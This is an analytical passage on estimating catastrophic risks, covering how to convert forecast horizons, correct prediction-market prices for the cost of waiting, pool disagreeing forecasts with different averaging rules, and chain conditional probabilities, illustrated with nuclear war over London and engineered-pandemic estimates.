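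In an earlier set of forecasts, published in March, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 0.067% chance of nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia in the next month. To compare this with an outside estimate of 1.3% a year, the team multiplied it by twelve to get 0.8% a year. Multiplying was harmless here, because compounding also gives 0.8%. Treating the result as a yearly estimate was riskier, because that assumes the monthly risk stays constant, and the team thought the crisis would quite likely become less acute.

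The 0.8% is the yearly risk if every month is as dangerous as March 2022, not a forecast for the year that followed. In the October forecasts, the risk for the year was three times the risk for the first month. Applying the same ratio to March would give a yearly risk of about 0.2%. The outside estimate is roughly in line with 0.8%, but six times as high as 0.2%.

Some forecasts have no closing date. Jacob Hilton, whose analysis the March forecasts drew on, had estimated the nuclear risk over the whole crisis, however long it lasted, and judged that 10% of that risk fell in the coming week. Samotsvety needed a figure for one month. The team started from 40%, which is four weeks at 10%, then adjusted down and guessed that Hilton would put roughly 25% of the risk in the month. A whole-crisis probability of 2%, for example, would become 0.5% for the month.

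The guess of 25% implies that the risk drops fast. If the first week has 10% of the risk, the other three weeks of the month have only 5% each. The guess also affects how far apart the two forecasts look. After the conversion, Samotsvety's chance of a nuclear exchange in the next month was about a quarter of Hilton's. With 40% in place of 25%, it would have been about a sixth, even though the original forecasts were the same. A guessed share like this belongs in the list of inputs to vary at the end.

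### An unknown rate

Extending a short forecast can overstate the long-run risk even if the true rate is constant, because the rate is uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly risk of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The risk in the first year is the average, 2.55%. Extending that rate over 26 years gives a total risk of 49%.

The correct calculation works out the long-run risk for each rate and averages the results:

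- at 0.1% a year, 1 − 0.999^26 = 2.6%
- at 5% a year, 1 − 0.95^26 = 73.6%
- average = 38%

The answer is lower because each year without the disaster is evidence for the lower rate, so the expected annual risk falls even though the true rate is constant. After ten years without the disaster, the probability that the rate is 5% has dropped from 50% to 38%, and the expected risk for the next year has dropped from 2.55% to 1.95%. After 26 such years, the expected risk is 1.1%.

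The gap between 49% and 38% appears whenever the value of a constant rate is uncertain. Because (1 − p)^T is a convex function of p, the average chance of survival is higher than the chance of survival at the average rate. The gap is small when the uncertainty is small. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 3% a year, the answer is almost the same as for 2.5%.

Converting a long-horizon forecast to a short horizon reverses the error. If the analyst's 38% is the only figure published, a reader who assumes a constant rate will calculate a yearly risk of 1.8%, below the analyst's first-year figure of 2.55%.

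For the same reason, the analyst should convert each forecaster's answer before pooling. If one forecaster estimates 0.1% a year and another 5%, averaging their yearly figures and then extending the result gives 49%. Extending each one first and then averaging gives 38%. However, the argument that extrapolations are too high depends on the true rate staying constant, and for some dangers there is reason to expect it to rise.

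### Competing risks

One catastrophe can also prevent another. Suppose each of two dangers would have a 30% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 if the other didn't exist. If they are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, rather than the 60% you get by adding them.

Because humanity can go extinct only once, two dangers with equal yearly risks are each the cause in half of that 51%, or 25.5% of all futures. Both 30% and 25.5% are reasonable answers to "how likely is this danger to destroy us by 2100?" The 30% figure ignores the other danger, while the 25.5% figure accounts for the chance that the other danger destroys us first. Only figures of the second type add up to the total.

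A forecasting question is normally about what will happen in the actual world, so the forecaster should already have allowed for the other dangers. It is doubtful that people do this when they consider one risk at a time. If a panel has also forecast the total risk of extinction, a simple check is to add up its forecasts for the separate extinction risks and see whether the sum exceeds that total.

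Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are harder to combine, because the first catastrophe changes the probability of the second without ruling it out. A large nuclear war could set back AI development by decades. Clancy raises the possibility that advanced AI could produce defences against engineered pandemics. The first catastrophe might also make the second more likely, in which case the two belong in a chain of conditional probabilities.

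Clancy wanted to estimate the pandemic risk in a world broadly like today's. The XPT experts gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100, but this included futures in which AI had already transformed the economy or humanity was already extinct. Clancy used the experts' totals to derive a 5.1% chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pathogens. As a stand-in for a transformation by AI, Clancy used the experts' 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year. Together these give a 30.1% chance of leaving the present kind of world by 2100. Clancy assumed that there would be no engineered pandemics after leaving it, and divided 10.25% by the roughly 70% chance of still being in that world to get 14.62%.

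The division overcorrects because it treats every future with an AI transformation by 2100 as free of engineered pandemics, but a pandemic in 2040 could come before a transformation in 2070. If both events have constant yearly rates, the pandemic risk without an AI transformation is about 12%. Clancy's choice errs towards a higher risk, which is cautious for a study of whether faster science is too dangerous.

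The original 10.25% is the right input for an expected loss, because a pandemic that never happens causes no deaths, whatever prevented it. The higher figure measures how dangerous pathogens would be if the world otherwise carried on as it is.

### Rates that change with technology

If the risk is split by forecast date, the rate changes in 2030 and 2050 only because the organisers asked about those years. A new technology could raise the risk at any time. Clancy wanted to estimate the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic before and after small groups become able to make far deadlier viruses.

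Call the rate before that point q0, the rate after it q1, and the year of the change t. The chance of reaching 2050 without a pandemic is then

(1 − q0)^(t − 2023) × (1 − q1)^(2050 − t) = 1 − P(2050).

With the correction for competing risks, the experts' forecasts were 1.26% by 2030 and 9.06% by 2050. If the change comes after 2030, the first figure gives q0, which is 0.18% a year. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, so somebody has to choose t. Clancy chose 2037 for the experts. Fourteen years at 0.18% leave a 97.5% chance of no pandemic by then. To bring that down to 90.94% by 2050, the remaining thirteen years need a rate of 0.53% each. (One of Clancy's tables has 0.58%, but the formula gives 0.53%.)

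For the superforecasters, with a change in 2038, the rate went from 0.04% to 0.08%.

A later change requires a higher new rate, because fewer years are left to account for the same total. For the experts, a change in 2030 would require 0.41% a year and one in 2045 would require 1.1%. Clancy wanted a high value that didn't depend too much on the exact year, and found that the result stays within 25% for any change between 2030 and 2040.

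The choice of method matters most for dates near the change in the rate. If the experts' rate jumps in 2037, Clancy's way of counting years gives a 2.3% risk by 2036, while spreading the risk evenly over 2030 to 2050 gives 3.7% from the same two forecasts.

The higher rate, 0.53% a year, is too high for an estimate that runs to 2100. The experts' forecasts imply a drop to 0.13% a year after 2050, perhaps because they expected defences to catch up. Clancy's model leaves this drop out, again to avoid understating the danger. Applying the 0.53% rate until the end of the century would give a 30% chance of a pandemic, about double the 14.62% from the experts' corrected forecasts.

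### Market prices

Forecasts from a prediction market need a further correction, because traders have to put up money and wait for the payout. Let x be the price of a share that pays $1 if the event happens within T years, let p be the true probability that it does, and let r be the yearly interest rate a trader could earn elsewhere. Assume for now that the market pays no interest and that traders care only about their average return.

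Someone who buys a "yes" share gives up x dollars now, which would have grown to x(1 + r)^T. The average payout is p. Buying is worthwhile only if p is greater than x(1 + r)^T, or

x < p/(1 + r)^T.

Someone who thinks the price is too high buys a "no" share for 1 − x. The average payout is 1 − p, so this is worthwhile only if 1 − x is less than (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T, or

x > 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T.

Even a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to correct a price between these bounds. For a ten-year contract on an event with a 1% probability, with interest at 4%, (1.04)^10 is 1.48, so the lower bound is 0.01/1.48, or 0.7%, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.99/1.48, or 33%.

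A price of 20% in a ten-year prediction market could persist even if every trader believed the probability was 1%. A "no" share would cost 80 cents and return about 24% on average over the decade, while a savings account at 4% a year would return 48%. The range of prices at which neither a "yes" nor a "no" share beats the savings account is 32 percentage points wide whatever the probability, which for a rare event is much larger than the probability itself. Even in a one-year market, an event with a 1% probability could trade anywhere from about 0.96% to 4.8%.

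Within the band, the price of a rare event is more likely to be too high than too low. Maresca (2026) explains why in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* At a price of 20 cents, a bet on the event ties up 20 cents and a bet against it ties up 80. A two-cent error in the price returns about 11% to a trader who bets on the event, but only 2.5% to one who bets against it. Underpriced rare events therefore attract buyers more easily than overpriced ones attract sellers, and prices drift towards 50%.

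The size of the drift in practice is unsettled. Page and Clemen, whose work Maresca cites, studied more than 500,000 transactions on the former exchange Intrade and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. But traders also have less information about distant events, and the effect of this is hard to separate from the cost of waiting in real data.

Maresca isolated the effect of a longer wait by simulating markets with language models as traders and giving them the same information whether the market closed in four days or in two years. The longer wait produced a bias of only 0.72 percentage points. The bias may be larger in real catastrophe forecasts, because the simulated traders may be more rational than people and two years is short for such a forecast. Even a bias of 0.72 points would be enough to turn a 1% probability into a price of about 1.7%.

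*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) measured the cost of waiting for Polymarket markets to resolve. In one of its examples, a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, "no" shares traded at around $0.96 for months. That price implies a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability, but the $0.04 discount is also roughly what a buyer would want for locking up money for most of a year.

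To estimate the discount, the researchers took contracts in which one side stayed at $0.90 or above for at least seven days and did not later collapse. They looked at the highest prices for each length of time to payout, where there should be almost no doubt about the outcome, and treated the gap below $1 as the discount for waiting. The average discount was 3% to 7% a year, depending on how they estimated it. Correcting for it removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for near-certain contracts to look more underpriced the further they were from payout. Any remaining doubt about the outcomes would make the discount look larger than it is.

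Gebele and Matthes model a price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor. Applied to "yes" shares, this gives the lower bound derived above, and applied to "no" shares, it gives the upper bound. The model can't hold for both kinds of share at once, because traders on Polymarket can exchange a pair of "yes" and "no" shares for $1 at any time, so the two prices must add up to about $1.

An analyst can use the discount to correct the price of the likelier side, but for rare events the corrected price gives little information about the probability. If "no" trades at $0.96 on a one-year contract, a discount of 3.1% a year, the lowest average the researchers found, puts the probability of "no" at 98.9% and that of the event at 1.1%. At 4.4%, their middle figure, the corrected probability of "no" is 100%. The analyst therefore can't tell from the price whether the event has a 1% chance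 or none.

The distortion is smaller in some Polymarket events with several possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen. Suppose the outcomes are A, B and C. A trader who holds "no" on both A and B is certain to receive at least $1, and gets a second dollar if C happens. Polymarket lets the trader convert the pair into $1 in cash and a "yes" share on C, so the trader gets most of the money back early. Gebele and Matthes found that the price of the near-certain side stays closer to $1 in these events, and closer still when there are more outcomes.

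Interest on positions also reduces the problem, and the two largest exchanges now pay it. In *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, Kalshi announced a rate of 4.05% on cash and open positions from 10 October 2024. As of December 2026, it pays a variable 3.50% to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket began paying interest in September 2025 and offers a variable 4.00%, but only in eligible markets. In March 2026, its site listed 13 eligible markets, on elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None was about a global catastrophe or ran beyond the 2028 American election.

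If the market paid 3.5% interest on the ten-year contract, a trader would recover seven-eighths of the 4% available elsewhere. The cost of waiting would fall from 48 cents per dollar to about 6 cents, provided the share price stays steady and the trader invests the interest at 4%. The bounds would become 0.01/1.06 and 1 − 0.99/1.06, or about 0.9% and 6.6%. In Maresca's simulation, paying interest restored about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

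That improvement depends on what traders would otherwise do with the money. Maresca notes that people who like risk may compare the market with shares rather than a savings account. If a trader expects to earn 7% a year elsewhere, interest of 3.5% replaces only half of that return, and the bounds go back to about 0.7% and 33%.

The price is further distorted if the disaster would close the exchange. People who bet on it would never collect, which pushes the price down. A long-dated price for such an event is not a reliable upper or lower bound on its probability. Forecasts from a panel or a site like Metaculus are better inputs because nobody has to lock up money to make them.

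## Pooling forecasts that disagree

Forecasts of the same event over the same horizon can still differ by a factor of a thousand or more. An analyst has to choose a pooling rule to combine them into one number. If the forecasts all lie between 10% and 90%, the common rules usually agree to within three percentage points. For a rare catastrophe, the choice of rule can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

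### The rules on one set of forecasts

Samotsvety (2022) asked seven forecasters how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October 2022. They answered 1%, 0.1251%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.0144% and 0.000001%, so the highest forecast was a million times the lowest.

Five rules, or families of rules, are in common use:

- The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number.
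- The *median* is the middle probability.
- The *geometric mean of odds* starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1−p). The pooled odds are O = (o1 × o2 × … × on)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so some people call it averaging log odds.
- A *trimmed mean* leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.
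- *Extremizing* raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, which pushes a probability below 50% towards 0 and one above 50% towards 1.

For the London forecasts, they give the following results.

| Rule | Pooled probability | One chance in about |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20% | 500 |
| Median | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Trimmed arithmetic mean | 0.083% | 1,200 |
| Trimmed geometric mean of odds | 0.066% | 1,500 |
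| Geometric mean of odds | 0.020% | 5,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with d = 1.5 | 0.00028% | 360,000 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. Without the 1%, it would fall from 0.20% to 0.07%. The geometric mean depends heavily on the lowest, and without the forecast of one in 100 million it would rise from 0.02% to 0.10%. Samotsvety remarked that with so few forecasts its pooled figures were fairly sensitive to each one. (The correction it made that month was also to a pooling error.)

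A single extreme forecast can distort either mean. The arithmetic mean of seven forecasts can't fall below a seventh of the highest, however absurd that forecast is. The geometric mean is zero if any forecast is zero.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it responds to extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. If the insider instead said 0.01%, a much stronger claim, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

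Another reason is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling the forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling. To update by Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose two forecasters give the event probabilities of 10% and 1%, and they then receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

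| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 36.8% | 30.9% |

A critic replied that the property is undesirable, because new evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The forecaster who gave the event a 10% chance then gave the evidence a 9.5% chance of appearing, and the one who gave the event 1% gave the evidence 5.45%. The first forecaster predicted the evidence better and so deserves more weight, about 64% to the other's 36%. With those weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is 36.8%, the same as when we pool first and then update. The arithmetic mean therefore also gives the same result in either order, provided the weights change with the evidence.

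Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that the best pooling rule depends on what the forecasters report. They consider two people who start with the same opinion about a coin and then watch different tosses. If each reports a probability for every possible sequence of tosses, geometric pooling gives exactly the answer they would reach by combining their evidence. Some other rules do too, and reports that detailed usually reveal the evidence itself. If they report only the probability that the next toss will be heads, the arithmetic mean comes close to the right answer, as long as both saw large samples of equal size.

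Most published catastrophe forecasts are of the latter kind, a single number for a single event. If one analyst has seen 100 accidents in 1,000 cases and another has seen 1 in a different 1,000, they will forecast about 10% and 0.1%. Their combined record is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%, which is the arithmetic mean. (Records that far apart would also suggest that they hadn't been studying the same thing.)

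The best way to pool forecasts also depends on how they are scored. Eric Neyman, who works on the theory of pooling, gives the example of two experts who say 10% and 50%. Whatever happens, some numbers in between will score better than picking one of the two forecasts at random would on average. If the penalty is the squared error (the Brier score), the number with the largest guaranteed improvement is the arithmetic mean, 30%. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it is the geometric mean of odds, 25%. The logarithmic penalties for forecasts of 1% and 0.01% can differ greatly, while the squared errors are nearly the same. Neyman nevertheless expects the geometric mean of odds to do better in practice under either score.

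### The questions behind the evidence

Tests on real questions mostly favour the geometric mean of odds. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremizing improved it further. An older experiment by David Seaver, with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the two means. But the individual probabilities were between 5% and 95%, where the two means give similar results.

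Sevilla relies on an analysis by Simon M, who compared the rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. The average logarithmic penalties were as follows (lower is better).

| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |

None of this evidence covers rare catastrophes. Simon M's calculation used forecasts from 1% to 99%, and six of the seven London forecasts fall outside that range. In Sevilla's later test on 899 Metaculus questions, 36% of the events happened. Rare events are also very hard to test on, and it would take thousands of resolved questions to learn which rule was right about London. If the true probability is 0.2%, a thousand questions will produce two events on average. At 0.02%, they will most likely produce none.

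The geometric mean may also score better simply because it is more extreme. When all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, it is always at least as far from 50% as the arithmetic mean. If a group of forecasters is too cautious, any rule that moves the result away from 50% will score better. To check this, Sevilla extremized both means by whatever power worked best for each. The geometric mean still had the lower logarithmic penalty, but its advantage shrank by more than three-quarters, from 0.022 to 0.005.

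### Extremizing and the base rate

The argument for extremizing is that forecasters may hold different evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence and both end at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one. Combined, it favours "no" by nine to one, so the pooled probability should be 10%, lower than either forecast. But if both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, each one's evidence would favour "yes" by three to one, and the pooled probability should be 50%.

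Ordinary extremizing assumes a starting point of 50%, which is a poor choice for a catastrophe. With d = 1.5, it cut the pooled London forecast from 0.020% to 0.00028%. If we instead assume that the forecasters started from a base rate of 1 in 10,000, extremizing away from that rate with the same d raises the forecast to 0.028%, so the starting point determines even the direction of the adjustment.

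Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a power for extremizing forecasts away from a common starting point. It is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.41 for three and about 1.73 for large groups. On Sevilla's 899 questions, their method had a logarithmic penalty of 0.351 when the starting point was 50%. The penalty fell to 0.340 when the starting point was 36%, the share of those questions that resolved yes. An analyst could not have known that share in advance, so the second figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Nobody has a comparable base rate for nuclear war or human extinction.

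It is also unclear whether forecasters are still too cautious. Simon M pointed out that, by Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. He thought it foolish to keep correcting for an old error, especially when forecasters can see each other's numbers and so share much of their evidence. Neyman also thought that the power should be chosen using data rather than his theorem.

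### The case for the arithmetic mean

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Sevilla's default with an example in which we choose between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that yields 500 with an unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so we should take it. If we use the geometric mean of odds instead, the gamble is worth about 5 and we should refuse it.

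Ord then lowered the second expert's forecast to 0.0000001%. The arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean drops to 0.001%. Using the geometric mean, the gamble would be a bad choice even if the prize were 500,000, although one of the two experts puts the chance of winning at 10%. Ord found this absurd. A catastrophe estimate has the same structure, with a loss in place of the prize.

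Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the same discussion that the arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the two experts is right and we have no idea which. Forecasts of 10% and 0.1% then each have a 50% chance of being correct, so the combined probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%. He thought this situation unusual, because every expert's forecast normally carries some information, and he favoured the geometric mean of odds as the default.

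The arithmetic mean also keeps the pooled risks of separate paths to catastrophe consistent with the pooled total. Suppose one expert gives 10% to an AI catastrophe and 0.1% to a nuclear one, another gives the reverse, and the two events can't both happen. Both experts then put the total risk at 10.1%. Pooling each path by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% per path and a total of about 2.1%, far below either expert's total. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% per path and a total of 10.1%.

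*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this objection with three events, exactly one of which must happen. A reader answered that you can rescale the pooled probabilities to add up to 100%. The reply was that the pooled probability of one event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the others.

In his reply to Ord, Sevilla agreed that the arithmetic mean is right for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and thought this was why Ord's example was persuasive. For experts who had already considered each other's arguments, he still leaned towards the geometric mean, but with much less confidence than before. He also argued that the pooled figure should be our best estimate of the probability given everything the experts said, and that this estimate can't depend on how we plan to use it.

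Sevilla later applied the exception to estimates of extinction risk. In a comment on *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a reader asked about estimates that came from fitting different curves to the same data and differed by many orders of magnitude. The reader had used the median. Sevilla preferred the arithmetic mean, because the spread meant that most of the uncertainty was about whether very large disasters were much more likely than some of the curves implied. He suggested reporting the median as well.

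How much weight a tiny forecast deserves depends on how it was produced. Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, doubted that good forecasters would ever disagree as much as in Ord's more extreme examples, unless one of them had decisive information or was joking. Sempere would give a lot of weight to a forecast if the forecaster would bet heavily at those odds. Ord replied that scientists often get such numbers by reporting a model's output without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. A forecast of one in a trillion produced this way is weak evidence, but it would dominate a geometric mean.

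High forecasts can be just as worthless. In the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100 and the ticket looks worth buying. Another reader applied the same ten numbers to the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people judge from the sequence's length, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. A rule that uses only the ten numbers gives the same answer to both questions, so it can't be right in both cases.

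### Nuclear risk under different rules

The research group CEARCH needed the probability that a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, for a study of whether to fund research into emergency foods. It had three estimates, of 60%, 8.96% and 0.0355%. CEARCH fitted a beta distribution (a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1) to them and took its mean, which was 20.2%. The analyst Vasco Grilo objected that this ignored the lowest estimate and proposed the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.61%. CEARCH had found funding the research 14 times as cost-effective as a leading charity, and Grilo's figure would reduce that to 2.5 times.

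CEARCH answered that it had only three estimates, two of them its own. Some experts think nuclear winter is almost inevitable after such a war and others think it very unlikely, and the group thought a figure of about 2% would be unjustifiably confident. Grilo replied that ignoring low estimates is overconfident too. His example was seven forecasts from 10% down to 0.00001%, each a tenth of the one before. Their arithmetic mean is 1.6%, about 160 times the median.

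CEARCH has the better case here, because the number is used to calculate an expected value and the estimates reflect competing views of the same physical question. But its result depends heavily on giving the 60% estimate a third of the weight. If that estimate had a weight of 10% and the others 45% each, the arithmetic mean would be 10%. Debating that weight would be more useful than debating the type of mean.

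Luisa Rodriguez's collection of war probabilities, in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* from 2019, has a similar spread. For a war between the two countries, it uses three yearly figures:

- 0.9%, from a model of accidental war based on past false alarms
- 0.24%, from a survey of 50 national security experts
- 0.01%, from superforecasters' answers about a nuclear attack that kills someone in Russia before 2021

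Rodriguez used the arithmetic mean, 0.38% per year, and explained in a footnote that there had been no time for a more formal method. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.13% per year. If the annual probability is constant, the total probability over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 is 8.7% using the arithmetic mean and 3.1% using the geometric mean of odds.

Rodriguez's four estimates for a nuclear war between any countries were much closer together, at 2.21%, 1.40%, 0.40% and 0.39% a year. Their arithmetic mean is 1.1% and their geometric mean of odds is 0.84%, so the choice of pooling rule makes little difference.

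The 0.9% in the US–Russia set is a median, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. A reader who fitted a curve to that interval found a mean of about 1.7%. The mean is the better input for calculating an expected loss, and using it raises the average of the three figures from 0.38% to 0.65%. The accidental-war model also leaves out deliberate attacks, so the estimates don't quite describe the same event.

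Trimming, which here means dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, can have a larger effect than the choice of mean. In March 2022, Samotsvety pooled eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion within a month. The result was 3.1 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) with all the forecasts and 24 without the highest and lowest. The individual estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts before trimming and from 7 to 61 after.

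Samotsvety used the trimmed figure because the outliers were so extreme. That is reasonable, since 0.0001 micromorts is a chance of one in ten billion, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence during a war in Europe. But trimming raised the estimate almost eightfold, from 3.1 to 24 micromorts, and someone who wanted a low number could have defended leaving the outliers in. For a person with 50 years to live, the higher figure means losing about ten hours of life on average, and the lower one about an hour and a half. Either figure supports the team's advice against evacuating.

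### Weights and shared evidence

Weighting some forecasts more than others can matter more than the choice of pooling rule. In Simon M's results, giving recent forecasts extra weight improved the score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.039. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the score by 0.029 without this weighting and by 0.022 with it. Weighting by track record did even better at first, but that advantage later faded.

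Favouring recent forecasts can also go too far. On the 650 Metaculus questions of Hassoun and colleagues, a median whose weights fell steadily with age had a Brier score of 0.151, worse than the plain median's 0.143. The latest ten or so forecasts had most of the influence, so the weighted median probably lost more accuracy by relying on fewer forecasts than it gained by relying on newer ones. Their own method, which starts from the same steady discount but adjusts it for probable shifts in opinion, scored 0.137. The average forecast in their data was 44%, so this too is evidence about ordinary questions rather than unlikely catastrophes.

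Track records are harder to use for catastrophes, because forecasters earn them on short-range questions. Someone might still give the superforecasters half the weight in the US–Russia set and each of the other sources a quarter. That lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.38% to 0.29% and the geometric mean of odds from 0.13% to 0.07%. But Rodriguez's superforecasters were forecasting the next two or three years, which is a reason not to give them much more than half the weight in a forecast to 2050.

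Sources that draw on the same evidence should share a single weight. Suppose two platforms each give 1% and an independent panel gives 5%. The plain average is 2.3%. If the users of one platform mostly copy the other, there are effectively two opinions, and their average is 3%. Hassoun and colleagues describe the forecasts on a Metaculus question as partial views of one common body of information, so adding more forecasters won't remove an error they all share. Shared information is also a reason not to extremize, because the agreement of ten people who have read the same report is hardly stronger evidence than the report itself.

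### Pooling AI forecasts

Averaging repeated forecasts from the same AI model reduces random variation but doesn't remove the model's biases. In the autumn 2025 season of Metaculus's tournament for AI forecasters, 86% of the prizewinners pooled several forecasts for each question. Several entrants who made fewer forecasts per question to save money reported doing worse.

Mixing different models helps with the shared biases. In an experiment, the forecasting company Mantic got its best results from a group of four: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a smaller model it trained on forecasting questions. Mantic included the smaller model partly because its errors differed from those of the others. Asking one model to answer as several characters brought little or no improvement in small tests at Metaculus. The AIA Forecaster system uses a supervising model to reconcile the answers of several agents,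 and this beat a single agent.

Many of these systems then adjust the pooled figure by Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to past questions. Extremizing is the special case in which the added constant is zero. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of AI forecasters on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in two seasons of the Metaculus tournament. But constants fitted to ordinary questions may be badly wrong for rare events. A multiplier of 1.5 with nothing added would turn a forecast of 0.1% into 0.003%.

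Some developers also set a minimum and a maximum for their forecasts. Among the autumn 2025 prizewinners, those who did so tended to score higher, probably because one confident mistake can lower a score more than many correct answers raise it. But with a minimum of 1%, a system that calculates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe will report 1%, which is ten times too high. Anyone who uses AI forecasts in a catastrophe estimate should therefore ask for the raw answers, before any scaling or limits.

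### Choosing a rule

The weighted arithmetic mean is the better default for an expected loss. Sevilla is right that there is only one probability to estimate, whatever its use, but the evidence for the geometric mean comes from questions with much higher probabilities. The geometric mean also allows one overconfident low forecast to remove almost all of the estimated risk. The drawback of the arithmetic mean is that one careless high forecast can create most of the estimated risk, so the analyst should check the reasons behind the highest forecast first and lower its weight if they are poor.

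The geometric mean of odds has the better record when the aim is an accurate forecast of an ordinary event or a starting point for later updates. It suits forecasters who have weighed all the evidence they could find and who don't give absurdly small numbers. If some do and the analyst can't tell which, the median is safer. The median, together with the range, is also the natural choice for describing what a group thinks.

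When the quantity of interest isn't proportional to the probability, it is better to calculate that quantity under each forecast and average the results than to pool the probabilities. Ord's example is an institution whose yearly chance of failure is either 10% or 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is about 10 years if the chance is 10% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%, for an average of 505. Pooling the probabilities first would give about 20 years with the arithmetic mean and about 100 with the geometric mean of odds.

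The analyst should choose the pooling rule, the weights and any trimming before seeing the results, and publish the result of the other main rule beside the chosen one. If both results lead to the same decision, the analyst doesn't need to settle the dispute. If they lead to different decisions, the analyst should next find out why the highest and lowest forecasters disagree.

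## Multiplying conditional probabilities

Pooling produces a probability for one event, which is usually only the start of a catastrophe. To estimate the risk to a person in London from a nuclear war between Russia and NATO, for example, an analyst must combine the forecast of war with the chances that the war reaches London, that the person is still there and that the explosion kills them. Two rules of probability connect these steps.

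The *chain rule* gives the probability that several events all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Every factor assumes that all the earlier events have happened.

The *law of total probability* adds up the different ways in which an event can come about:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A).

A chain that runs through A covers only the first term. Its product is therefore a lower bound on P(C), and it equals P(C) only if C can't happen without A.

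### A Londoner's risk in March 2022

Samotsvety's March 2022 estimate of a Londoner's risk of nuclear death within a month had four steps:

- nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia in the next month, 0.067%
- a nuclear weapon hits central London, given such warfare, 18%
- a well-informed resident can't get out beforehand, 25%
- a person dies if a bomb drops on London, 78%

The first two probabilities multiply to 0.012%, the chance that a weapon hits London. Multiplying by 25% gives 0.0030%, and multiplying that by 78% gives 0.0024%, or 24 in a million. The 78% is the share of people who would die, which is also the probability that a resident picked at random would die.

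Not all the forecasters liked this division. Some preferred to begin with the chance of any direct fighting between Russia and NATO. Others wanted to split the second step further because they disagreed about how likely a limited strike on London was.

J. Peter Scoblic, who studies nuclear weapons at the think tank New America, thought the estimate was too low and its first step badly chosen. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no past record to start from. Russia and NATO do have a long record of approaching conventional war and avoiding it, and Scoblic thought conventional fighting was 95% likely to precede any nuclear exchange.

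He started by estimating a 5% chance of a conventional war that kills at least 100 troops within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war turns nuclear. Multiplying these gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month at a constant rate. He attached heavy caveats to both numbers. The 5% was the midpoint of "below 10%", and the 25% blended his own judgement with a wide range of answers from experts he had asked informally.

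| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warfare within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit | 18% | 65% |
| Unable to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| Death if a bomb drops | 78% | 78% |
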